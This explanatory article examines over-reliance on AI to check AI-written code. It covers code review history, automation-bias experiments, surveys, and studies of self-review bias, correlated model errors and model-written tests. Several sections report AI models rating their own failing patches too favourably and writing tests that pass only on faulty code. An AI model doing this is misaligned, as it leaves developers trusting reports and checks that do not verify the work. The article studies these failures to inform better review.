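# Over-reliance on AI to check AI-generated code

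## What it means to have AI check AI-written code

Over-reliance on AI to check AI-generated code means accepting an AI system's judgment of AI-written code more often than its accuracy warrants. A programmer describes a change in plain English to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes the code, and the programmer then asks the same model, or a similar one, whether the code is right. Many developers now give the whole job to a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and keep working until it reports the task finished. An agent can write code, write and run tests for it, review the result and summarise its work before anyone has seen the code.

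How much harm comes from having AI check AI-written code depends on how good the AI's check is and how much of their own checking people drop because of it. An AI reviewer that finds real bugs helps a team that keeps checking as carefully as before, but it can leave the team worse off if people stop doing checks that would have caught more bugs.

### Pull requests and code review

Most software teams keep a shared main copy of their code and discourage anyone from changing it directly. A developer works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the main copy after review. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its *About pull requests* describes what a pull request's page contains. The page has a conversation, a history of the changes, the results of automated checks such as tests, and a "diff" that shows line by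 line what the change adds and removes. It also shows whether any required review or check is still missing. When none is missing, someone presses the merge button to add the change to the main copy.

Code review is the reading of a code change between the opening of a pull request and its merging, but the practice is much older than the pull request. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces its formal version to 1976, when Michael Fagan set out a procedure of scheduled meetings with a trained moderator and written checklists. Fagan reported that such inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. They were also slow. Open-source contributors, who could not meet in person, exchanged comments by e-mail and later on web pages, which was faster but less rigorous.

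In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared why people at Microsoft review code with what their reviews achieve. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and those mostly dealt with minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team, kept colleagues aware of each other's work, and produced alternative solutions. An AI reviewer can take over some of the bug-finding, but it cannot give the team an understanding of the code unless somebody reads along.

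### One change from prompt to merge

GitHub sells a coding agent, part of Copilot, that follows roughly the path described above. A developer assigns it an issue, which is a written request for a change. GitHub explains that the agent works in the background, runs Copilot's review tool on its changes, revises them and opens a pull request before asking the developer for a review. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), automatic scans look for known security weaknesses and leaked passwords along the way, and the agent summarises what it did about any problems. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended the full version of its automatic reviewer to pull requests opened by the agent, which had previously received a limited version. A change can therefore go through two rounds of AI review before any human reads it.

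In an invented example, an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders over $50. Its managers mean $50 paid after any discount voucher, but the developer writes only "free delivery on orders over $50" in the issue and assigns it to an AI agent.

1. The agent has to settle on a meaning for "orders over $50", and it takes the price of the goods before vouchers. The developer could have asked for its interpretation before any code existed. She did not.
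2. It writes a dozen lines of code that are correct on that interpretation. She could have followed the work in the session log, but she is at lunch.
3. It writes two tests. A $60 basket should get free delivery and a $40 basket should not, and both tests pass. A person looking at the two examples might have noticed that neither includes a voucher. Nobody looks.
4. It reviews its own changes, finds a confusing variable name and a duplicated line, and fixes both. The log would have shown her that the review raised nothing about the pricing rule. She leaves it closed.
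5. It opens a pull request with a summary: free delivery added, all tests passing, review comments resolved. The diff is one click away. She reads the summary, sees the green ticks and approves.
6. She merges the change without trying the shop with a voucher, which would have taken a minute. From then on, a customer who fills a basket with $60 of goods and uses a $20 voucher pays $40 and still gets free delivery.

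Every statement in the agent's summary was true, but the agent had guessed wrong about what the request meant. The tests and the review both relied on that guess, so they didn't give the developer the separate assurances they seemed to.

The wording around such tools can encourage this. GitHub's announcement of the self-review feature tells developers that by the time the agent tags them, "someone already went through it," where "someone" is the agent itself. CodeRabbit, which sells a competing AI reviewer, describes the last steps of the path in *We watched developers approve bugs in 30 seconds* (2026). Many of the developers its staff met at three conferences had the agent that wrote their code also check it, then accepted the verdict without a follow-up question. This account is anecdotal and gives no count, and CodeRabbit has a commercial interest, but it illustrates step 5.

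### Justified reliance and over-reliance

The developer in the example may have behaved sensibly. Nobody can check everything, and people routinely rely on compilers, calculators and colleagues. Reliance is justified when the verdict is right often enough, and a mistake would do little enough harm, that further checking isn't worth the effort.

Whether approving code on an AI's verdict counts as over-reliance depends partly on how much work a missed defect would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 AI-approved changes contains a serious defect, and that a careful 15-minute reading finds half of these defects. Reading all 50 changes takes twelve and a half hours. If a defect takes ten hours to fix after release, the reading saves only five hours on average, so relying on the AI's verdict is justified. If the code handles payments and a defect takes 200 hours to fix, the same reading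 saves 100 hours on average, and skipping it is over-reliance, even though the developer has done the same thing with the same tool. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's verdicts more often than is justified, so a single bad approval is weak evidence of it.

The term "over-reliance" can also mislead people about why they make mistakes with computer support, as Alberdi et al. (2009) warn. Because it sounds like too much trust, organisations turn to training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Defining the term by how often people accept a verdict leaves the cause open. One possible cause is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's name for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A developer satisfices by treating passing tests and a clean AI review as good enough and reading no further.

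### Automation bias

Psychologists identified a version of this problem, called automation bias, in aircraft cockpits long before software teams encountered it. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's advice replace one's own search for evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a developer merges a bug because the AI reviewer left no comment on it. It also produces errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a developer accepts the reviewer's suggested "fix" to code that was already correct.

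Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic laboratory test in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

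| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had only their instruments. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

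Even so, the aided group did better overall, by five points. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67, so their own watching added almost nothing, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. The unaided students, judging from their totals, handled nearly all of the twelve events on which the aid failed. A student who used the aid and still watched the gauges that closely could have scored about 95, so over-relying on the aid lowered the aided group's average by about six points.

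The students underestimated the aid, so blind faith does not explain the result. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They knew that it failed and still let its failures through, so they would have learned nothing new from a reminder that "AI can make mistakes." Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

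The effect also appeared among pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could consult, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. The same pilots later wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In a second student experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error, which suggests that adding another approver may not solve the problem.

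The cockpit experiments show that people who know an aid can be wrong will still let it replace their own checking, but not how strong this tendency is among programmers. Students in the experiments could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, though they had only seconds to do it. A developer can take all afternoon but has no such gauge, only code that takes effort to understand. The greater effort probably makes skipping the check more tempting, while the extra time and professional responsibility make it less tempting.

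### How common the practice is

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. 47% of respondents said their organisations have AI coding agents review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The percentages are best taken as a rough indication, because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells separate AI review and has an interest in both findings.

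In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. It is less clear how thorough these reviews are, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Most respondents (74%) also said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This guards against acting on a wrong flag (an error of commission) but not against missing a bug that the tool never flagged (an error of omission).

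Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for the result. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* puts responsibility on the developer who presses the merge button. When LeadDev asked about a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% named the person who requested it and 14% named the person who approved it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used public GitHub records rather than self-reports. It examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 59% had comments from AI only, 10% from humans only and 31% from both. Some of the pull requests without a recorded review may still have been read, since a developer can read a diff closely and merge it without commenting.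 In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' went without review slightly less often (29% against 35%). However, humans alone reviewed only 8% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests in those projects, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something, and the rest included remarks as slight as "thanks".

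*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds little difference in how often agent-written and human-written code goes without human review. In an average project, 34.5% of agent-written and 30.5% of human-written pull requests merged with no human review. But the pull request's own author was the only human reviewer in 40.1% of agent-written cases, against 21.5% of human-written ones. One could find this reassuring, because if the agent is the true author, the person who set it to work is a second, independent reader. But that person may read only a summary of the change, as the developer who asked for free delivery did.

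## How independent a model's check of its own code is

If the person merging a change reads only its summary, the AI reviewer's approval is most of the evidence that the code works. The strength of that evidence depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches from the model that wrote the code. A model may be good at spotting bugs in general but still overlook the kind it tends to write, so a review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer's errors differ from the writer's.

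### What an approval is worth

Let p be the share of changes that contain a defect before review. Let s be the reviewer's catch rate, here the share of defective changes that it flags, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of correct changes that it flags. The chance that an approved change is defective is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The part before the slash is the share of all changes that are both defective and approved, and the part after it is the share that are approved, defective or not.

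Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI-written changes are defective (p = 0.20) and that the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones (f = 0.10), so it approves 720 of those 800. If it catches 80% of the defective changes, it approves the other 40, and 5.3% of its 760 approvals are wrong. If it catches only 40%, it approves the other 120, and 14.3% of its 840 approvals are wrong. A team would struggle to tell these two reviewers apart from day to day, because both find real bugs and approve most changes, and the worse one holds up fewer. If the catch rate fell to 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, 20% of approved changes would be defective, the same share as before the review.

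*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to define "verifier gain" as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before checking. In the example, the verifier gain is 14.7 percentage points for the better reviewer and 5.7 for the worse one.

The catch rate in the formula has to be the rate for the code under review. A model might catch 80% of the bugs in a test set of human-written code but only 40% of the bugs in its own code. A team that relied on the first figure would expect about one in 19 approvals to be bad, when the actual rate would be about one in seven.

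### When two reviewers miss the same bug

An obvious response is to add another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs and their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Real reviewers tend to find the same bugs hard, which makes their errors correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers that judge the same items. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, and r for the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

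m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

When the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same bug. If the correlation is 1 and they have the same miss rate, they miss exactly the same bugs. If each reviewer misses 20% of bugs and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. That is three times the 4% they would both miss if their misses were independent. The second reviewer misses 60% of the bugs that the first one missed.

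A second reviewer still helps even if its misses are correlated with the first's. In the earlier example, one reviewer with an 80% catch rate left 5.3% of approved changes defective. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates can also block a change, and the two raise false alarms independently. The share of approved changes that are defective drops to 1.2% if their misses are independent and to 3.6% if the correlation is 0.5. In either case the pair holds up 19% of correct changes instead of 10%, so correlated misses remove much of the benefit of a second reviewer without reducing the number of correct changes it holds up.

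### Self-review in the same conversation

When a developer asks a model "is this right?" straight after it has written some code, the model reviews its own work with the whole conversation still in view. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether that setting changes the verdict. They gave models real issues from GitHub projects, chosen because a weaker model had failed to solve them, together with the relevant files. Each model wrote a patch (a set of edits to the existing code), and the project's own tests determined whether it worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a new session where the patch appeared in the user's message with no sign of who had written it.

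The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. A model that rated at random would score 0.5, and one that always rated the working patch higher would score 1.

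The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new session, 0.92 when it did so in the next reply, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch. This means that out of 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch, it put about 1, 8 and 11 in the wrong order, respectively. The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would not have changed it. It fell because the ratings rose mostly for patches that failed, and a developer can't fully correct for that by requiring a higher score before merging.

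The bias appeared when the model had actually written the patch. When it rated another model's patches, presented as if they were its own earlier replies, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the layout of the conversation does not explain the drop. Anyone choosing a reviewer would therefore not find the problem by testing candidates on a fixed collection of other people's code.

Khullar and colleagues looked for the cause in a companion experiment on patches with security flaws. In a new session, they told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point, so naming the author does not by itself cause the effect. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it answered made no consistent difference either.

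The paper attributes the AUROC figures to Claude Sonnet 4 in one place and to GPT-5 in another. Each model also wrote its patch in one go rather than over a long agent session. Still, the result supports opening a new session before asking for a review, which takes almost no effort.

### A new session or a different model

In a fresh-context review, the same model checks its work without the conversation that produced it; a cross-model review also changes the model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the options on 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model then planted five errors in each document, 150 in all. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions and used a program to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

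Fresh-context review had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for self-review, a gap that could easily be due to chance. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct, and is high only if both are high.) The comparison was slightly imperfect because the self-reviewer could see the original request and the fresh-context reviewer could not. A new session that did receive the request scored 23.8%. Asking for another review in the same conversation scored lowest, at 21.7%, partly because it produced more false alarms.

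These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect fresh-session ratings in the self-attribution experiment, but judging that a patch probably fails is easier than locating each of five errors. Song's experiment also added the errors after the writing was finished, so they did not come from a misunderstanding earlier in the conversation. The experiment therefore probably understates how often a model repeats its own mistakes when it reviews them.

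Changing the model made more difference than changing the session. One fresh-context review plus one review by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The two models missed partly different errors, but their misses overlapped more than chance would produce. Both missed 65 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same catch rates would both have missed about 54. By the formula above, the correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

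GPT-5.4 may also have been the stronger reviewer. In the 29 documents where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a gain that could be due to chance. The advantage of a second model may not extend to code. On the ten Python modules, fresh-context review by Claude had a higher F1 than review by GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%), and GPT-5.4's overall lead came from the tutorials.

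*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only code, and the mistakes were natural rather than planted. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems. A separate prompt then showed each draft to one of the two models, which had to return a final program without running anything. Hidden tests scored the programs before and after this review.

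| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 and fixed three, so a different viewpoint was not enough on its own to improve them. Claude did improve GPT-5.5's programs, but only to just below the level Claude reached when writing the programs itself, so it may have been solving the problems afresh more than reviewing. The study's design also made damage more likely, because the reviewer had to return a program and could not just approve the draft.

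The strongest evidence for same-model review in the same table comes from GPT-5.5, which fixed 21 of its own 33 failures on a second pass. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude gained nothing from a second pass because it had already done most of its checking while writing the code. Claude took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 37 models solve and check problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They did not test coding. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, and both gained very little from checking their answers again. Older models, which hardly ever used such phrases, gained more. On average, checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when it checked a related model's, and most when it checked answers from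 another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

### How alike different models are

A second model helps less if models across the industry make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

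Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since a question with one tempting wrong answer will mislead people in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate these two causes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its best member alone scored 71.8%, and nine independent judges of the same quality would have scored 22 percentage points higher than the panel. Grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them explained only a small part of that gap, so the models shared errors that weren't explained by how hard people found the questions.

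Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes, k / [1 + (k − 1)r], where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The right answer to such questions is more debatable than whether a program passes its tests, so these figures may not apply to code.

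Studies of AI-written programs also find shared errors. They build on earlier research into N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for the same missile-defence problem, then ran the programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

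In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the agents the original specification and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 trial cases. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would enclose them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in three programming languages.

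Voting still helped, cutting the average number of inputs that caused a failure from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. At the 95th percentile, where only one program or group in 20 did worse, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed bugs that only one program had, but it did not remove the bug that programs shared.

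Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that failures were not independent. A majority vote among five programs brought 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model had written all five. Failures coincided most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

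Neither experiment tested reviewers, but a reviewer has to work out what the code should do before it can tell whether the code is wrong. If two models would write the same bug, one will probably accept it as correct when reviewing the other's code.

A reviewer's accuracy can matter more than how much it differs from the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models to judge true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share did not fall at all. In the formula, the share of bugs that both reviewers miss also depends on how many each misses alone. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of bugs, with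 an error correlation of 0.5, jointly miss 5.5%. Two that each miss 20% jointly miss 8.8%, even with a lower correlation of 0.3.

### Errors that the code does not reveal

Some bugs look like correct code to any reviewer who does not know the rule they break. Zietsman (2026) tested this with three sets of five planted bugs and had every reviewer examine each bug five times. The first set contained textbook errors, such as a leap-year rule that mishandled century years. Claude caught all five every time, although it had also written the code. A model can evidently find familiar kinds of bugs in its own code.

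The second set of bugs broke the conventions of particular fields. Claude caught three of these bugs in every review, caught a fourth in four of five reviews, and never caught the fifth. The fifth bug estimated interest rates between two dates along a straight line, where bond traders use a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the calculation correct. In an earlier run, comments in the code had stated the conventions, which gave Claude something to compare the code with, so Zietsman removed the comments and started again.

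Four reviewers checked the third set, two of them running on Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows how many of five reviews caught each bug.

| What the bug got wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
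| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated in every review that the swapped figures were the official ones, while Gemini caught the error every time, so a review by a different model would have exposed this bug. The medical bug allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to stand as a patient's main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. All 20 reviews missed it, whichever model did them.

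Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, so the results don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary software. The results also depended on small hints. Amazon Q caught the gas bug in all five reviews until Zietsman deleted an unused line that revealed it.

The free-delivery bug is an example of this. Nothing in the code shows that the shop's managers meant the $50 to be counted after vouchers, and they had not published the rule anywhere a model could have learned it. A second model would have helped only if it had guessed differently from the first and the disagreement had prompted the developer to ask what the rule was.

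## Tests, assertions and explanations written by the model

A test runs the code, so it may catch errors that a reviewer would miss, but somebody has to decide what result the test should expect. If the model that misread the requirement also makes that decision, the test can expect the wrong result and pass because the code produces it.

### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which is called a test oracle. The oracle is often an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Running the program shows its actual output but not the correct output, and the difficulty of determining the correct output is called the test oracle problem. A passing test therefore shows only that the code does what the test's author expected.

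Suppose the online shop's managers want a 5% discount on orders of ten or more items. A model misreads this as "more than ten" and writes:

```python
def discount(items):
    if items > 10:
        return 0.05
    return 0
```

The condition should have been `items >= 10`. The developer asks for tests, and the model writes three assertions:

```python
assert discount(9) == 0
assert discount(10) == 0
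assert discount(11) == 0.05
```

All three pass. They run every line of the function, and they look careful because they check the boundary and the numbers on either side of it. But the second one is wrong, because an order of ten items should get the discount. An assertion based on the managers' rule, `discount(10) == 0.05`, would have failed and exposed the bug. As it stands, a colleague who later corrects the code will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction broke something.

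The other two assertions are right but can't detect this bug, because the correct and faulty versions return the same results for 9 and 11 items. The free-delivery tests had the same weakness because neither basket included a voucher.

### Generated tests that preserve bugs

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a generated test passes only if the code behaves incorrectly. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects and planted small faults, such as a changed comparison or constant. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the change and the faulty version from after it, then wrote a test and revised it over up to six turns until it passed. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty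 and the correct code.

| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Cannot tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

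Tests that enforced the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it by at least 3.5 to 1 in every project. The procedure favours this result because a test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. Test generators normally discard any test that still fails after revision, so they would have discarded the few that revealed the fault. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests checked that the code raised an error. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary call crash, and the generated test passed only if the call crashed.

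When the researchers reapplied each fault to later versions of the project, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still required the faulty behaviour at the end of the period studied. Nearly all the others no longer applied because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The projects' own later tests would have caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

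Claude had little besides the code from which to work out what each change was meant to do, and the faults were artificial. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used written task descriptions and faults that models had made. Five models wrote programs for three sets of tasks. For each task, the researchers kept a wrong program whose fault was hard to expose and asked the model that had written it for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new session from the task description alone.

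A new session restored a model's ability to rate its own patches in the self-attribution experiment, but it was not enough here. When the new session contained both the description and the faulty code, the tests caught 13 percentage points fewer faults than with the description alone, and did barely better than tests based on the code alone. Even with the description available, the models seem to have taken their expected results mainly from the code. Asking them to reason step by step first, or to check their tests afterwards, did not close the gap.

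A developer would not have noticed the difference from test coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run. Coverage averaged above 95% for every model, both in the original conversation and in a new session with only the description.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found the same weakness in the expected results. They collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in model-written programs and tested them with generated test suites chosen for high coverage or a similar measure of thoroughness. For 32% to 39% of the faults, on average, a suite included an input that made the program give a wrong answer, but the assertions flagged just 1% to 2% of the faults. In the discount example, `discount(10)` triggers the bug, but the assertion beside it accepts the wrong answer. These rates do not apply to model-written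 bugs in general, because the researchers had first excluded the 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs whose bugs almost any test could expose.

Real bugs in human-written code mislead models too. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave models the buggy and repaired versions of 318 Java methods from open-source projects. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if their characters matched, even if Java stored them as different types. The buggy version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model wrote a test that required "false".

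On average, 3.8% of the tests the models wrote from buggy code enforced the bug and 3.0% revealed it. Of the tests they wrote from the repaired code, 0.5% enforced the bug and 8.5% would have revealed it. The models that wrote the most bug-revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write the most bug-enforcing tests from buggy code, so choosing a more capable model may not solve the problem.

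### Tests written without the faulty code

Hiding the code from a model stops it from copying the code's behaviour into the tests, but the model can still misread the task the same way it did when writing the code. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models write 50 tests for each of a set of programming-contest problems, working from the problem descriptions. They then ran the tests on wrong programs that people had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of those programs, and they caught every known wrong program for fewer than one problem in ten.

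The models' own programs passed these generated tests easily, and did much better on them than on the official tests where a problem had both. Ma and colleagues also found that the models' mistakes were more clustered than people's, which were more varied. Both findings fit the correlated errors seen in code review. The three models are now old, so the catch rates may understate what current models can do.

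Models can write useful tests when someone supplies the right expectation. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), researchers turned ten real bug fixes into written business requirements and asked five models for assertions. The assertions agreed more closely with the requirements than with the existing program. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that generated tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for the projects' existing tests. That comparison covers tests written while a bug is being fixed, when somebody already knows what went wrong. It is good evidence that models can help stop a known bug from returning, but weaker evidence that they can find a new one.

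An agent's report that it wrote and ran tests may also mean less than it seems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the test files that agents wrote while fixing GitHub issues in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. For each of the five models whose files they analysed, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 such statements and five assertions. A printed value helps an agent explore the program, but the model still has to judge whether the value is right. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files. When the researchers asked it to, it wrote them for nearly every issue but solved 359 of 500, the same number as before.

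### Whether programmers can spot a wrong assertion

An assertion is usually much shorter than the code it checks, so a developer might review the model's assertions instead of all its code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can judge assertions reliably. They recruited 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, and gave each ten items to judge.

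Each item showed a short function, a description of its purpose and an assertion about the value it returned. The participants assumed that the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described it accurately. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct result. The researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions, and showed each assertion under one of five conditions:

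- an exact comment, which meant the same as the assertion;
- an over-specified comment, which was stricter than the assertion;
- an under-specified comment, which left out something the assertion required;
- an incorrect comment, which was too strict in some cases and too loose in others;
- no comment.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five for both kinds of assertion and was no higher when they were right. Neither programming experience nor experience with language models predicted accuracy.

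These rates make human approval a weak filter. Suppose that 10% of a model's assertions are wrong and that programmers accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. By the formula used earlier for AI reviewers, 7.1% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong. The programmers would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

Participants spent longer on incorrect assertions that they rejected (123 seconds on average) than on those that they accepted (97 seconds). This doesn't show that more time would have helped them catch more errors, since people may slow down once they notice something odd.

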